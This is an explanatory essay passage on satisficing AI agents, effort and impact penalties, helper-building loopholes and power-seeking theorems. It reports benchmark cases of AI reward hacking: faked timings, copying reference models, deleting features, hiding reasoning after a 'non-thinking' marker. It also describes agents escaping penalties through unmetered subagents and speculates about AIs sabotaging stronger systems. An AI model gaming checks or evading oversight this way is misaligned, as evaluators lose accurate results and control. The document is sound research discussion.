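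A long search also makes the top-level check less reliable. Suppose the cleaner can think of 1,000 drastic plans, each with a true expected utility of 0.90, and the agent's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. A drastic plan passes the threshold of 0.95 only if the error is at least 2.5 standard deviations in its favour, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. A cleaner that looks at five drastic plans has about a 3 per cent chance of finding one that wrongly passes. A cleaner that looks at all 1,000 will find about six, and if drastic plans free the most space, it will choose one of them. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but minimising over a long list selects the plans it wrongly passed. A related point on LessWrong concerns agents that try to minimise their impact on the world. If the measure of impact has a subtle flaw, an agent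 that pushes the measure towards zero is more likely to exploit that flaw than a mild agent that accepts a fairly low figure.

*InferenceBench* (2026) was designed to measure engineering skill, but it also compares the two kinds of search. The task was to speed up a server for a small language model, Mistral-7B, on one graphics chip within two hours. AI agents had full control of the machine and could install or write any software. Conventional search programs had the same task but could change only documented settings of existing server software, such as how many requests to process at once. The best search program reached 11.53 times the speed of a plain baseline, averaged over four kinds of workload, and the best agent reached 8.08 times. Some agents faked their timings. The search programs had no comparable way to cheat, because none of the settings they could change would stop the server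 from doing the work. They could still reduce the model's accuracy, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely, so they too had to pass an accuracy test.

The exception isn't clearly defined. A photo compressor that discards details people won't notice relies on a model of what people notice, and if it learned that model, it no longer qualifies. "Small" is also vague. The space of legal chess moves is entirely formal and far too large to list, but a program that searches it for the strongest move still can't do anything except move a piece. For that sort of program, the limits on what its options can affect seem to matter more than how many options it has.

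*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that aim at a target instead of a maximum. It uses a different condition, under which an agent may optimise a function internally provided that the function doesn't depend solely on the state or history of the world. For example, the agent may, within set limits, maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over different actions. The condition excludes the cleaner, because the number of bytes on a disk is a fact about the world. Read strictly, it also excludes the compressor, because the length of a stored file is such a fact too. Yudkowsky's rule, by contrast, allows the compressor because of the space the compressor searches, and would forbid maximising entropy if the agent had to use a learned model to do it.

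### Parts that nobody wrote

Both rules depend on somebody knowing which parts the agent has. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats an agent as a physical thing made of smaller pieces, and uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping those pieces from working against each other or against the whole. The disk cleaner is a mild case because its programmer can read its code and see what it minimises, whereas a part that the agent acquired through learning has no such code.

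*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how training could produce such subroutines. Training is itself a search, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the changes that improve its score. The best-scoring system may sometimes be one that runs its own search, with an objective that only resembled the intended one during training. If saving storage usually went along with success in training, a learned agent could develop something that works like the minimising cleaner, even though its designers wrote no such subroutine and gave it no such score. The paper describes this as a risk and does not claim that it is inevitable.

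A designer who follows Yudkowsky's rule in every line of code could therefore still end up with a part that breaks it. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* responds by requiring programmers to write the decision algorithm by hand, so that it can't emerge from training. This requirement is demanding because it covers the choice of both actions and plans. It also doesn't address what happens inside any learned model that the algorithm consults.

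### Systems that scored by saving time

Researchers have set AI systems many tasks of the form "make this faster without making it worse". The disk cleaner's task is similar, except that it saves bytes rather than seconds. The systems in these experiments were not satisficers, and none combined a top-level rule of accepting "good enough" with a separate part that pushed on the score. Their behaviour is evidence of what pressure on a narrow score does, but not of how often a satisficer would create that pressure.

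In an early case, researchers tried to prevent runaway computation in GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, by limiting the processor time that candidate repairs could use. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. GenProg only had to keep processor time under a limit, not minimise it, but the limit still didn't prevent this failure because it applied to the wrong quantity. The paper gives no frequency for this behaviour and collects cases that its contributors found surprising, so it can't indicate how common such results are.

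A more recent task comes from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The system has to speed up a program that trains a language model. Its score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, and lower is better. Halving the time improves the score by the same amount whether the program took an hour or a second, so no running time is ever low enough. The trained model must also stay close to a reference copy, which means that the absolute differences between the two models' weights must add up to less than 5.3.

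A system can satisfy that constraint perfectly by copying the reference model and skipping the training. This is *reward hacking*, getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did something of the sort in almost every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent repetition with ten runs, all of which another language model classed as hacks. Adding a sentence that forbade o3 to copy the reference model didn't help, and neither did longer, clearer instructions. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacks to three in ten, but o3 went back to hacking when the author reworded the task as a casual request from a colleague. The project lasted only a week, the samples were small, and the author tested the judge on only a few examples. Still, the ten out of ten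 matches METR's finding, and the task is about as close as any to minimising a quantity under a constraint.

Some models tested on Manish Shetty and Naman Jain's GSO benchmark did the real equivalent of deleting the backups. The task is to speed up existing software, and a solution counts if it passes correctness tests and achieves at least 95 per cent of a human expert's speed-up. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 examine each solution several times and took the majority verdict. On average, they classed 30 per cent of a model's attempts as reward hacks, and 18 per cent of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. Some models had stored the answers to repeated calls or tailored the code to the test data, and some had deleted features of the software to make it look faster.

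GSO's target is a fixed level, like the instruction to get below 60 GB, but the models still hacked. The cleaner can stop at 50 GB because dropping the caches gets it there easily. Matching an expert programmer, as GSO requires, is hard, and a system that can't reach its target honestly is under pressure to cheat, even if it would reliably stop once it got there. Shetty and Jain also found that hacks became rarer as they raised the required speed-up, because most were crude and didn't save enough time.

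*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer search helps when the score is passing tests rather than saving resources. Coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. They could see tests for each separate feature, but not a further set that used the same features in combination. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened, which suggests that the agents weren't simply giving up too early. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a model that can't make features work together would show a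 gap even if it never tried to game the tests.

*InferenceBench* used newer models in runs from April 2026 and found less gaming. The speed score had no upper limit, and the server had to keep at least 95 per cent of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. Of 180 runs, 117 passed every test, and an AI judge flagged 11 for forbidden behaviour such as substituting another model or returning text written in advance. When people checked 50 of the judge's decisions, they found no false accusations and one missed violation. In the most blatant case, a server reported generating 118 million words or word fragments per second and answered 122 questions correctly, just above the minimum of 121.6.

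That server's accuracy is almost exactly at the required level, as one would expect if it had given up as much accuracy as it could for speed. The other runs don't follow this pattern, though. If agents routinely traded accuracy for speed until they reached the limit, many of the passing runs would lie just above 95 per cent, but raising the requirement to 97 per cent would have disqualified only one of the 117.

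The agents' search habits probably explain much of this. The agents were told to keep improving the score until time ran out, but the typical run tried just one set of non-default settings for the server software in two hours. In 105 of the 180 runs, the agent got a server working, tried at most one such set and submitted a result that passed. One agent spent roughly its last 90 minutes checking that its server still worked and restating its plan. Giving three of the models more time did not help much. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.37 times the baseline speed with two hours and 3.24 times with eight, partly because longer runs more often ended in a broken server or a flagged one. Despite their instructions, the agents mostly behaved like Simon's house seller, so we can't infer much from their results about how much slack a part would use up if it searched as hard as the disk cleaner does.

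## When low effort becomes the thing maximised

An agent that stops when the car is pink and an agent that does as little work as it can may behave alike for a long time. Both buy one tin of paint, spray one car and leave the rest of the street alone. But the first has no preference between plans that take more or less work, while the second ranks every plan by effort and looks for the lowest, which makes its own effort a narrow score, like the bytes on the disk.

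A designer who wants an agent that stops can easily end up with one that tries to reduce its effort, because the obvious way to put "do not try so hard" into a utility function is to penalise effort.

### What a charge for effort does

With such a charge, the agent maximises

U − λC

where U is the utility of the outcome, C is the effort spent (computing time, energy or memory) and λ is the price of one unit of effort.

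This gives a maximiser with capped utility a reason to stop. In the earlier example, the agent kept adding precautions, each of which halved a chance of failure that began at 4 per cent. If the effort each precaution takes lowers utility by 0.004, the first three are worth taking, because they add 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 to expected utility. The fourth would add only 0.0025, so the agent skips it.

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022), Megan Kinniment applied the same idea to the search for a plan. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. A designer can therefore give it a utility function that penalises its own thinking.

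Her model is a slot machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays c for each ticket and finally cashes in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is m, the next one beats it with probability 1 − m, and by (1 − m)/2 on average. Another ticket is therefore worth (1 − m)²/2, and the player should stop once this is no more than c, which happens when

m ≥ 1 − √(2c)

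If each ticket costs 0.02, the player stops at the first one worth at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If each costs 0.00005, the player waits for one worth at least 0.99, which takes a hundred on average. If the price is above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying. Similarly, an agent choosing among plans takes the first one whose value exceeds a threshold, and a larger penalty for thinking lowers that threshold.

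This agent follows the rule of Stigler's buyer, who counts the cost of searching, though its behaviour looks like satisficing. It is still a maximiser, so it has no reason to turn itself into one, and Kinniment suggests that mildness of this sort might be reflectively stable by default. But the stable part is the aim of maximising U − λC, and the agent searches mildly only while searching hard adds to C.

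### Charging for time

LessWrong lists a 2019 proposal by Linda Linsefors that uses time as the measure of effort. Her agent maximises

U(T) − λT

where T is the time at which the outcome counts, measured from the start of the task. The agent chooses T as part of its plan. A fixed deadline would be simpler, but the designer doesn't know in advance when more work will stop being worthwhile.

U has to be bounded, and the penalty λT then limits how long the task can last. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the agent never chooses a T of more than 100 hours, because beyond that the penalty would exceed the most it could gain. In general, T can be at most (Umax − Umin)/λ.

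Linsefors preferred physical time to a count of computing operations because the time a helper takes still counts, so an agent can't avoid the penalty by delegating. But an agent can save time by using more of everything else, so being in a hurry doesn't make it mild. If one sprayer takes three hours and a hundred machines take five minutes, using the hundred machines lowers the penalty from 0.03 to less than 0.001. A reader made the related objection that the agent still searches for the best combination of plan and T.

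The utility function also ignores whatever happens after T. Linsefors worried about leaving a strong optimiser running without a goal. If it wasn't sure that T had passed, it would keep acting in case it hadn't, even as that became less likely. She suggested rewarding the agent for being off at time T, with "off" defined by whether a person shown the state of the world would agree that the agent, its subagents and its successors had all stopped. That brings back the problem of recognising a helper, which penalising time was supposed to avoid.

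### Extreme ways of saving effort

The easiest way to lower C is to do nothing. Kinniment describes an agent that must solve puzzles of increasing difficulty and is penalised for the computation it uses. If the puzzles are easy, it stops once it is confident enough in its answers, which is what the designer wanted. If they are very hard, or the penalty is very high, it does best to give up as soon as it realises this, and it may switch itself off. That is a fairly safe way to fail, but the designer has to set λ low enough for the agent to do any work.

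With a smaller penalty on effort, the agent may still skip work that the designer wanted, such as looking at the car after spraying it or asking the owner which car she meant. Kinniment expects a practical penalty to cover carrying out a plan as well as choosing it, because the two are hard to separate. The penalty would therefore favour simple plans in general, and a designer could not make the agent search less intensively without also changing which plans it prefers.

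The agent can also have the work done where C does not measure it. For example (with invented numbers), painting the car might take 100 units of computation on the agent's own metered processor, while building a helper to do it takes only 10. The helper then uses 10,000 units on an unmetered rented machine, and the car is just as likely to end up pink.

| What the meter counts | Paint the car | Build the helper | Agent that minimises effort | Agent with a budget of 150 |
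|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own processor | 100 | 10 | Builds the helper | Accepts either plan |
| The helper as well | 100 | 10,010 | Paints the car | Accepts only painting |

If the meter measures only the agent's own processor, the effort-minimiser has to build the helper, while the agent with a budget may or may not build it. A designer who notices this might tighten the budget, but a budget of 50 rules out painting the car and leaves building the helper as the only plan that passes.

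An agent that maximises U − λC also builds the helper for any positive λ, because the two plans have the same U and building the helper has a lower C. Even if the helper lowered the chance of a pink car by 0.01, the agent would still build it if λ were above about 0.00011 per unit of C.

If the meter counts the helper, a tiny penalty per unit is enough to prevent this. Suppose the helper raised the chance of a pink car from 0.96 to 0.9999, a gain of about 0.04. At 0.000005 per unit, the penalty for its extra 9,910 units would be about 0.05, which is more than the gain.

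It is hard to decide which computation belongs to the agent. The till at the paint shop runs a program because the agent placed an order, and the owner thinks about colours because the agent sent her a message. As Kinniment points out, the penalty should cover the thinking of the agent's delegates and successors, but not all the thinking that people will ever do. Penalising all computation would avoid this problem, but the agent could then improve its score by switching off other people's computers.

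One of Kinniment's readers suggested instead penalising the use of negentropy, roughly the supply of usable energy that every physical process depletes. This penalty would cover a helper running on any kind of hardware, but the designer would still have to specify whose energy use counts.

### The lazy person and the servant

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a person instead of a machine to make the argument about helpers. In their example, somebody who hates doing any more work than necessary seems safe to be around until he sees a reasonable chance of creating a much harder-working servant to do all his work from then on.

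They then drop the assumption that he hates work and suppose he just does the job and stops. Even then, creating a more industrious mind to do the job may be no more trouble for him than doing it himself. The man who hates work corresponds to the effort-minimiser in the invented example, and the man who does the job and stops corresponds to the agent with a budget of 150.

The argument is much stronger for the man who hates work, because he has a reason to build the servant. The man who merely stops is like a satisficer with a mild plan that meets its threshold, so he may build the servant but has no reason to prefer doing so.

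An effort-minimiser has no reason to build a helper that takes more work to build than it saves, and building a mind is normally harder than painting a car. If building the helper took 1,000 units of effort instead of 10, the agent would paint a single car itself. With fifty cars to paint, it would build the helper, because painting them all itself would take 5,000 units. The helper saves effort only after the tenth car, so it matters that the servant in the argument does all the work "forever after". An agent with one small task has less reason to delegate, although this protection shrinks as helpers become easier to build.

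The shorter page on laziness from If Anyone Builds It adds that a lazy AI would not mind curing its laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do it. This is plausible for an agent that merely stops. But an agent that maximises U − λC, and counts its own future effort in C, would refuse the cure because working harder later would increase C. It could still build a separate helper whose effort was not counted in C.

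Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish being lazy from being easily satisfied. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether a friendly and reliable genie could talk them into wiping out malaria. Someone may leave the world alone only because changing it is hard, and a more capable agent achieves more with the same effort. The pink-car agent took three precautions when the penalty for each was 0.004. If it becomes a thousand times more efficient and λ stays the same, it takes thirteen. A designer would have to keep raising λ for the agent to stay equally mild.

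### Whether a flawed charge can protect itself

A reader told Kinniment that her agent would build a copy of itself without the effort penalty, because it wants only its own thinking to be efficient, not the copy's. She replied that she expects any practical measure to have such loopholes. She hopes that even a poor measure will make the agent search less hard, and so make it less likely to find them.

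Suppose the agent can avoid the penalty for computing by delegating its computation. At the first step it hasn't yet delegated anything, so its computation is still penalised and it takes the first good-enough action it finds. If the penalty is high and many good-enough actions don't involve delegation, the agent will probably take one of those.

Kinniment also describes how this protection can break down. An agent that escapes the charge completely has no reason to search mildly, and it becomes an ordinary maximiser at the next step. If the chance of escape at each step is a constant p, the chance of escaping within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent after 1,000 steps. Keeping it below 1 per cent over the same number of steps would require p to be about one in 100,000. A partial escape can also lead to further escapes, because the agent then searches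 harder and is more likely to find a way round the rest of the charge. A small change in the charge could then produce a sudden change in behaviour.

A further difficulty arises if the agent knows that loopholes exist. In the ticket game at a price of 0.02, suppose one ticket in 1,000 is a loophole worth 100, because it frees the player from all later charges. The chance of finding it adds about 0.1 to the value of each further ticket, five times the price, so the player keeps buying until the loophole turns up, however good the best ordinary ticket is. Kinniment's protection therefore works only if the value of a loophole, multiplied by the chance of finding it in one more look, is less than the charge for that look. This is more likely in a short task, where escaping the charge saves little.

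Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to give real agents stable mildness, although she thinks the general direction is worth more work.

### The same trouble with side effects

A designer can also try to limit how much an agent changes the world, rather than how hard it works. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from altering the world extensively even if its goal was simple or dangerous. In a basic version, the agent maximises U − λD, where D is the distance between the world it brings about and the world that would have followed if it had done nothing.

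The reference entry *low impact* lists several extreme solutions for minimising D, too. An agent that cures cancer could keep D small by making sure that just as many people die each year as before. It could manipulate its programmers into behaving as they would have if it had done nothing. It could even make an enormous effort to spread across galaxies and keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected course.

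The penalty may also become the same for every plan. Any action eventually alters the weather, so an agent that foresees this may count every plan as having the greatest possible impact. It would then behave as if there were no penalty. A formula that somebody wrote on a whiteboard had the opposite problem. Its penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. According to the entry, an agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties.

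Helpers are also a problem for low-impact agents. Suppose two agents have the same task, and each would take over if the other failed. Each reasons that the job would get done without it, so each counts its own impact as almost nothing, although together they may change a great deal. The *low impact* entry credits Armstrong with this observation and adds that an agent might build such a backup for itself.

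Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. The robot can assemble three nearby pieces into a subagent with the same abilities as its own. One kind of penalty compares the world after each turn with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing on that turn. As *(In)action rollouts* explains, the robot can build the subagent and then do nothing for ever. From then on, its actions match the do-nothing comparison, so it is penalised for building the subagent but not for the subagent's work, just as the effort-minimiser counts 10 units and leaves out 10,000.

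In the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one side argued that the single penalty for building a subagent could be large enough, because the measure can account for what the subagent will do later. Designers would then not need to define a subagent. Armstrong thought they would, and that how to define one in general was an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Another point in the thread was that designers have to set the penalty low enough to allow the agent some action, and building a subagent may then carry a lower penalty than any safe way of doing the job.

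Comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent never acted closes this loophole, because changes then count whatever causes them, including the subagent. But it also gives the agent a reason to interfere with anything else that might move the world away from that baseline. An effort meter has a similar problem. It misses a helper's effort if it covers only the agent, but extending it to the whole world gives the agent a reason to control the whole world's computers.

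The *low impact* entry also proposes a more modest use for an impact measure, listing a plan's largest effects for the operators to review. An effort meter could likewise flag the plan that takes 10,010 units. The agent would no longer be rewarded directly for a low reading, but if it wanted its plans approved, it might still prefer plans the meter failed to flag.

### Charging trained models for length

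Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI companies would not train a model against doing too much, because tenacious agents are more profitable. They also predict that such training would produce only a superficial fix, because they consider mild planning an unnatural structure. Researchers do, however, train reasoning models against writing too long a chain of thought before they answer, since every token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time.

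*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes penalising length as a way to balance accuracy against token use. One common formula, set out in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is the reward minus β times the response length. This is U − λC with length as the effort. Training on it rewards a model for giving up quickly on problems it will probably get wrong, as in Kinniment's puzzle example. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a version that removes this incentive by scoring a correct answer as 1 minus a length penalty and a wrong answer as 0, whatever its length.

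Simple length penalties often make models less accurate, according to *Think Dense, Not Long*. One cause is that they penalise the steps that lead to the answer as much as the rambling around them. Some newer methods try to penalise only the rambling, and others penalise length more on easy questions than on hard ones.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave each correct answer a bonus that shrank as the answer got longer, and gave wrong answers nothing. The bonus fell steeply among short answers and hardly at all among long ones. After they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, its average response to such problems fell from 1,629 tokens to 218, and its accuracy from 92.6 to 90.1 per cent. On 30 hard competition problems it used 29 per cent fewer tokens and was about as accurate as before. Only 26 of the trained model's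 1,319 responses to the easy problems still had a separate thinking section, but all 30 of its responses to the hard problems did. A penalty on effort should produce this kind of mildness, reducing work where more work gains little.

A larger bonus for short answers did more harm. At the strongest setting, the same model's accuracy on the competition problems fell from 54.7 to 42.3 per cent. Ling and colleagues also tried GRPO, a training method that rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same question. When all the answers in a group were correct, their rewards differed only because of length, and the rescaling magnified those small differences. Ling and colleagues report, without giving figures, that answers shrank very quickly and the model optimised only for length. The disk cleaner's choice has the same form, because only the narrow score separates the plans that pass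 the threshold.

Hybrid models can either think first or answer directly. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied three of them after further training in the direct mode alone. Nine of the trained versions became more accurate, and their internal activity moved towards the pattern of the thinking mode. Reversing that shift removed between 42 and 79 per cent of the improvement. Two other versions had shifted in the opposite direction and become less accurate. Reversing their shift made them more accurate, so the procedure wasn't simply damaging the models. The results suggest that pressure for good results can bring effort back into a mode designed to avoid it, although these models weren't evading a penalty for effort.

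Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined a clearer case of evasion. A common training method rewards a correct direct answer more than a correct answer after thinking, and it counts a response as direct if it opens with the marker that ends the thinking section. Some models learned to write the marker and then reason at length anyway. In one such model, "non-thinking" responses to competition problems averaged 10,845 tokens, only about 9 per cent fewer than the 11,976 for thinking responses.

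Gan and colleagues responded by measuring more of the work. For each question, they set a limit for direct answers at twice the average length of the final solution in the thinking responses, and they penalised any direct answer that exceeded it, even if it was correct. Their models used about half as many tokens as the originals and were more accurate, and disguised thinking appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of direct responses on every benchmark. This is much like extending the meter to cover the helper, but it was far easier because these models wrote everything in a single response whose tokens the trainers could count.

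## Whether a satisficer that may become a maximiser will do so

A threshold rule permits a satisficer to become a maximiser or build one, but does not require it to. The pink-car agent can spray one car, reach 0.96 and stop. Whether it stops there or rewrites itself depends on how it chooses among adequate plans and how often it has to choose.

### How the agent picks from adequate plans

Suppose four plans pass the threshold of 0.95. The agent could spray one car (0.96), spray three (0.999), seize every car within reach (0.9999) or turn itself into a maximiser (0.9998, allowing for a small risk that the rewrite fails). The threshold rule permits all four, so some other part of the agent has to choose between them. If that part takes the plan with the highest score, the agent seizes the cars, as a maximiser would. If it takes the first adequate plan, the result depends on which plan the agent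 tends to think of first. If it picks a plan at random, with equal chances, the agent seizes the cars or becomes a maximiser half the time.

That figure of one half depends on how the agent lists its plans, so a random draw has no definite probability of producing a drastic plan until someone fixes the list. If the agent counts seizing the cars from the north end of the street and from the south end as separate plans, three plans in five are drastic. If it instead counts ten ways of spraying a single car as separate plans, only two in thirteen are drastic.

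One reason to expect drastic plans to take up more of the list is that an agent with more resources can do more different things.

### When power opens up more outcomes

Agents with very different goals might all seek power, in the sense of keeping their options open, for instance by staying switched on, because power is useful for many goals. Earlier theorems about this dealt with agents that choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to other ways of choosing, including choosing at random and choosing after learning from experience. The extended theorems cover a satisficer that is equally likely to choose any adequate option.

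An invented example shows how the result works. A robot can stay in its garage, which leads to one outcome, or take the keys to a paint shop, which lets it bring about either of two others. The three outcomes have utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, in some order, and θ is 0.5. In four of the six possible orders, staying in the garage is adequate and so is one of the shop outcomes, so the robot stays half the time. In the other two, both adequate outcomes require the keys. Averaged over all six orders, the robot takes the keys two times in three. If the keys opened up 99 outcomes instead of two, the average would be 99 times in 100.

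The theorem compares all the utility functions that assign the same set of numbers to the outcomes in different orders. Suppose the outcomes that need power contain n separate copies of the outcomes that don't, where a copy is a set produced by swapping the outcomes' labels. Then the orders that make the agent more likely to seek power outnumber those that make it less likely by at least n to one.

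A maximiser in the robot's position would also take the keys in two-thirds of the orders, so satisficing gives no protection by this measure. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a forum post that shares the paper's title, explains that the result depends on how easily changing the utility function redirects the agent, not on whether the agent chooses the best option. The post lists an agent that minimises expected utility among those the theorems cover.

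Having more options is not enough to produce the result. Suppose the keys gave the robot only a choice between two gambles, one with a 70 per cent chance of the first shop outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the second, and the other with those chances reversed. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, and θ is 0.8, neither gamble ever reaches the threshold. The robot stays in the garage whenever staying there is the valuable outcome, and it never has an adequate reason to take the keys.

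The result also depends on this satisficer picking at random. With the same threshold and utilities, a robot that always considers the garage first and takes the first adequate option, as Simon's house seller does, stays put in four of the six orders. A designer who can control the order of the search therefore has some protection that the theorem leaves out, although an agent that thinks up its own plans may not keep to that order.

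David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much theorems of this kind bear on the risk that AI will soon threaten humanity's survival. Such a theorem does not by itself predict what the pink-car agent will do. Averaging over every order makes sense for a designer who has no idea which outcomes the utility function will favour, but this agent has one particular utility function, and its designer knows that ordinary spraying scores well. The agent could also gain power without becoming a maximiser, for example by taking the keys, painting one car and giving them back.

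### Many small changes

Small chances of a bad change add up over many changes, as the small chances of escaping an effort charge did for Kinniment's agent. As an invented example, suppose each change independently has a 2 per cent chance of adding a permanent hard-optimising part, such as the disk cleaner. After 100 changes, the chance that the agent has at least one such part is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

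The picture improves if the agent also loses such parts. Suppose an agent without one gains it with a 2 per cent chance at each step, and an agent that has one loses it with a 20 per cent chance. In the long run, the part is present for a fraction

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20)

of the time, or about 9 per cent. Which figure matters depends on the damage. A part that only wastes electricity does little harm if it is usually absent. But the chance that one appears at some point in the first 100 steps is still 87 per cent, and a cleaner needs only one visit to erase the backups.

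The result also depends heavily on the removal rate. If the chance of losing the part at each step were 0.2 per cent instead of 20 per cent, the part would be present about 91 per cent of the time. A part that deletes the agent's checks could lower its removal rate without any aim of protecting itself. For a change to the agent's main rule, the rate may be close to zero. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect maximiser adopts only policies that are also optimal, so if the pink-car agent became a perfect maximiser, it would have no reason to go back to accepting less.

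Assuming that the changes are independent can overstate the danger. If all the bad changes would come from a single flaw in how the agent writes subroutines, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it has this flaw, the total risk would stay at 2 per cent whether the agent made 100 changes or 1,000. This is because an agent without the flaw would never add a hard-optimising part, even though an agent with it might do so every time.

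### Which imperfections grow

These calculations assume that every change carries the same risk. Tětek and colleagues studied agents whose earlier choices can make later ones worse. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an outward action and the policy that will make the next choice. That policy can be its current one or a different one.

They compared the growing loss from imperfect optimisation with the losses from a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs and too heavy a discount on the future, none of which grows. The table shows the worst-case losses from their formulas for three of the four imperfections, for an agent that can earn at most 10 in total and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9.

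| Imperfection | Possible loss at step 1 | At step 30 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts choices worth up to 0.01 less than the best | 0.01 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Misjudges probabilities by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The three errors are in different units, so the first column doesn't show which is worst. More importantly, only the top row changes. An agent with wrong beliefs still does what it believes is best, so it won't hand control to a policy it expects to do worse.

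A satisficer belongs in the top row. If the best available policy is worth V and the threshold is θ, the satisficer may fall short of the best by up to V − θ. This tolerance grows as the agent becomes more capable, even if θ stays fixed. When the best plan the pink-car agent can find is worth 0.96, a threshold of 0.95 lets it fall short by up to 0.01. Once it can find a plan worth 0.9999, the same threshold lets it fall short by up to about 0.05.

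The loss grows because the agent judges its whole future only once, at the start. An agent that could earn 10 and had a threshold of 9 might therefore become useless from step 23. If every later version of the agent applied the threshold afresh to everything it could still earn, the loss would never exceed 1. But the threshold rule doesn't require later versions to keep applying it.

The theorem doesn't predict that a satisficer will drift towards maximising. It measures loss in terms of the agent's original utility, and becoming a competent maximiser of that utility would reduce the loss.

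### Whether hard optimisation is simpler

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that satisficers will tend to become maximisers. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a planner that just pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, avoids overdoing it and builds nothing that pushes harder. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but don't cite a particular study. They offer their examples of lazy people and hard-working servants as simplified illustrations of it.

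They accept that training could produce a language model that behaves lazily and turns down some invitations to build a servant. But they doubt the laziness would last in an AI capable enough to cure cancer and able to reflect, grow and modify itself.

The theory of self-modification supports the claim about stability, since a perfect maximiser has no reason to abandon its rule and a satisficer may abandon its own. The claim about simplicity is harder to assess. A threshold rule needs only one number, θ, that a maximiser doesn't, and it may be easier to run because the agent can stop searching early. A requirement to build nothing that optimises harder than the agent does is more complicated, because the agent has to recognise such things among all the programs, machines and organisations it could bring about. The argument is therefore more convincing against a mild agent that stays mild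 than against a bare satisficer.

A simpler structure is also no more likely to appear than a more complex one unless something selects for simplicity. Training might, and so might an agent that tries short plans first, but a programmer who writes a decision rule by hand can choose the longer version. So Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction assumes that the AI comes out of training or rebuilds itself under pressure for results, and that this pressure eventually removes any restraint its developers added.

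### Why an AI might not want a stronger successor

Some of the usual arguments for AI risk can also support the prediction that an AI will not improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that a capable AI could have almost any goal, that power helps with most goals, and that it is hard to give an AI the goal one intends. But he points out that an AI considering building a better AI faces the same problem, because the new AI may have a different goal and will be better at achieving it.

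An AI that makes paperclips might try to solve this by copying its goal into its successor. If the goal counts only the clips that an AI makes itself, the copy will compete with the original for steel. Salib also considers two AIs that share a single score, or one AI that retrains itself on the same score, but training can still produce different priorities. The first AI may come to value bending metal because bending earned its rewards, while the second may discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The second AI makes more paperclips, but the first sees it as wasting metal that should have been bent.

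Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an AI learns to pursue something that correlated with reward during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

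Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities. He expects it to learn first to see the danger of a stronger successor, then to improve itself, and last to make sure that a successor shares its goals. An AI needs to know that it has goals before it can deliberately improve itself, and that knowledge is most of what it needs to see the danger. Making sure that a successor shares its goals is probably hardest, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with those goals. As evidence, he noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the danger but didn't yet seem very good at machine learning research.

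If Salib is right, an AI of roughly human ability would stop improving itself until it could do so safely. Competition might still force it to continue, as it does with human developers, but Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than humans, for example by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human attempts to build stronger systems. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than people usually assume, but he does not rule out several other routes to disaster.

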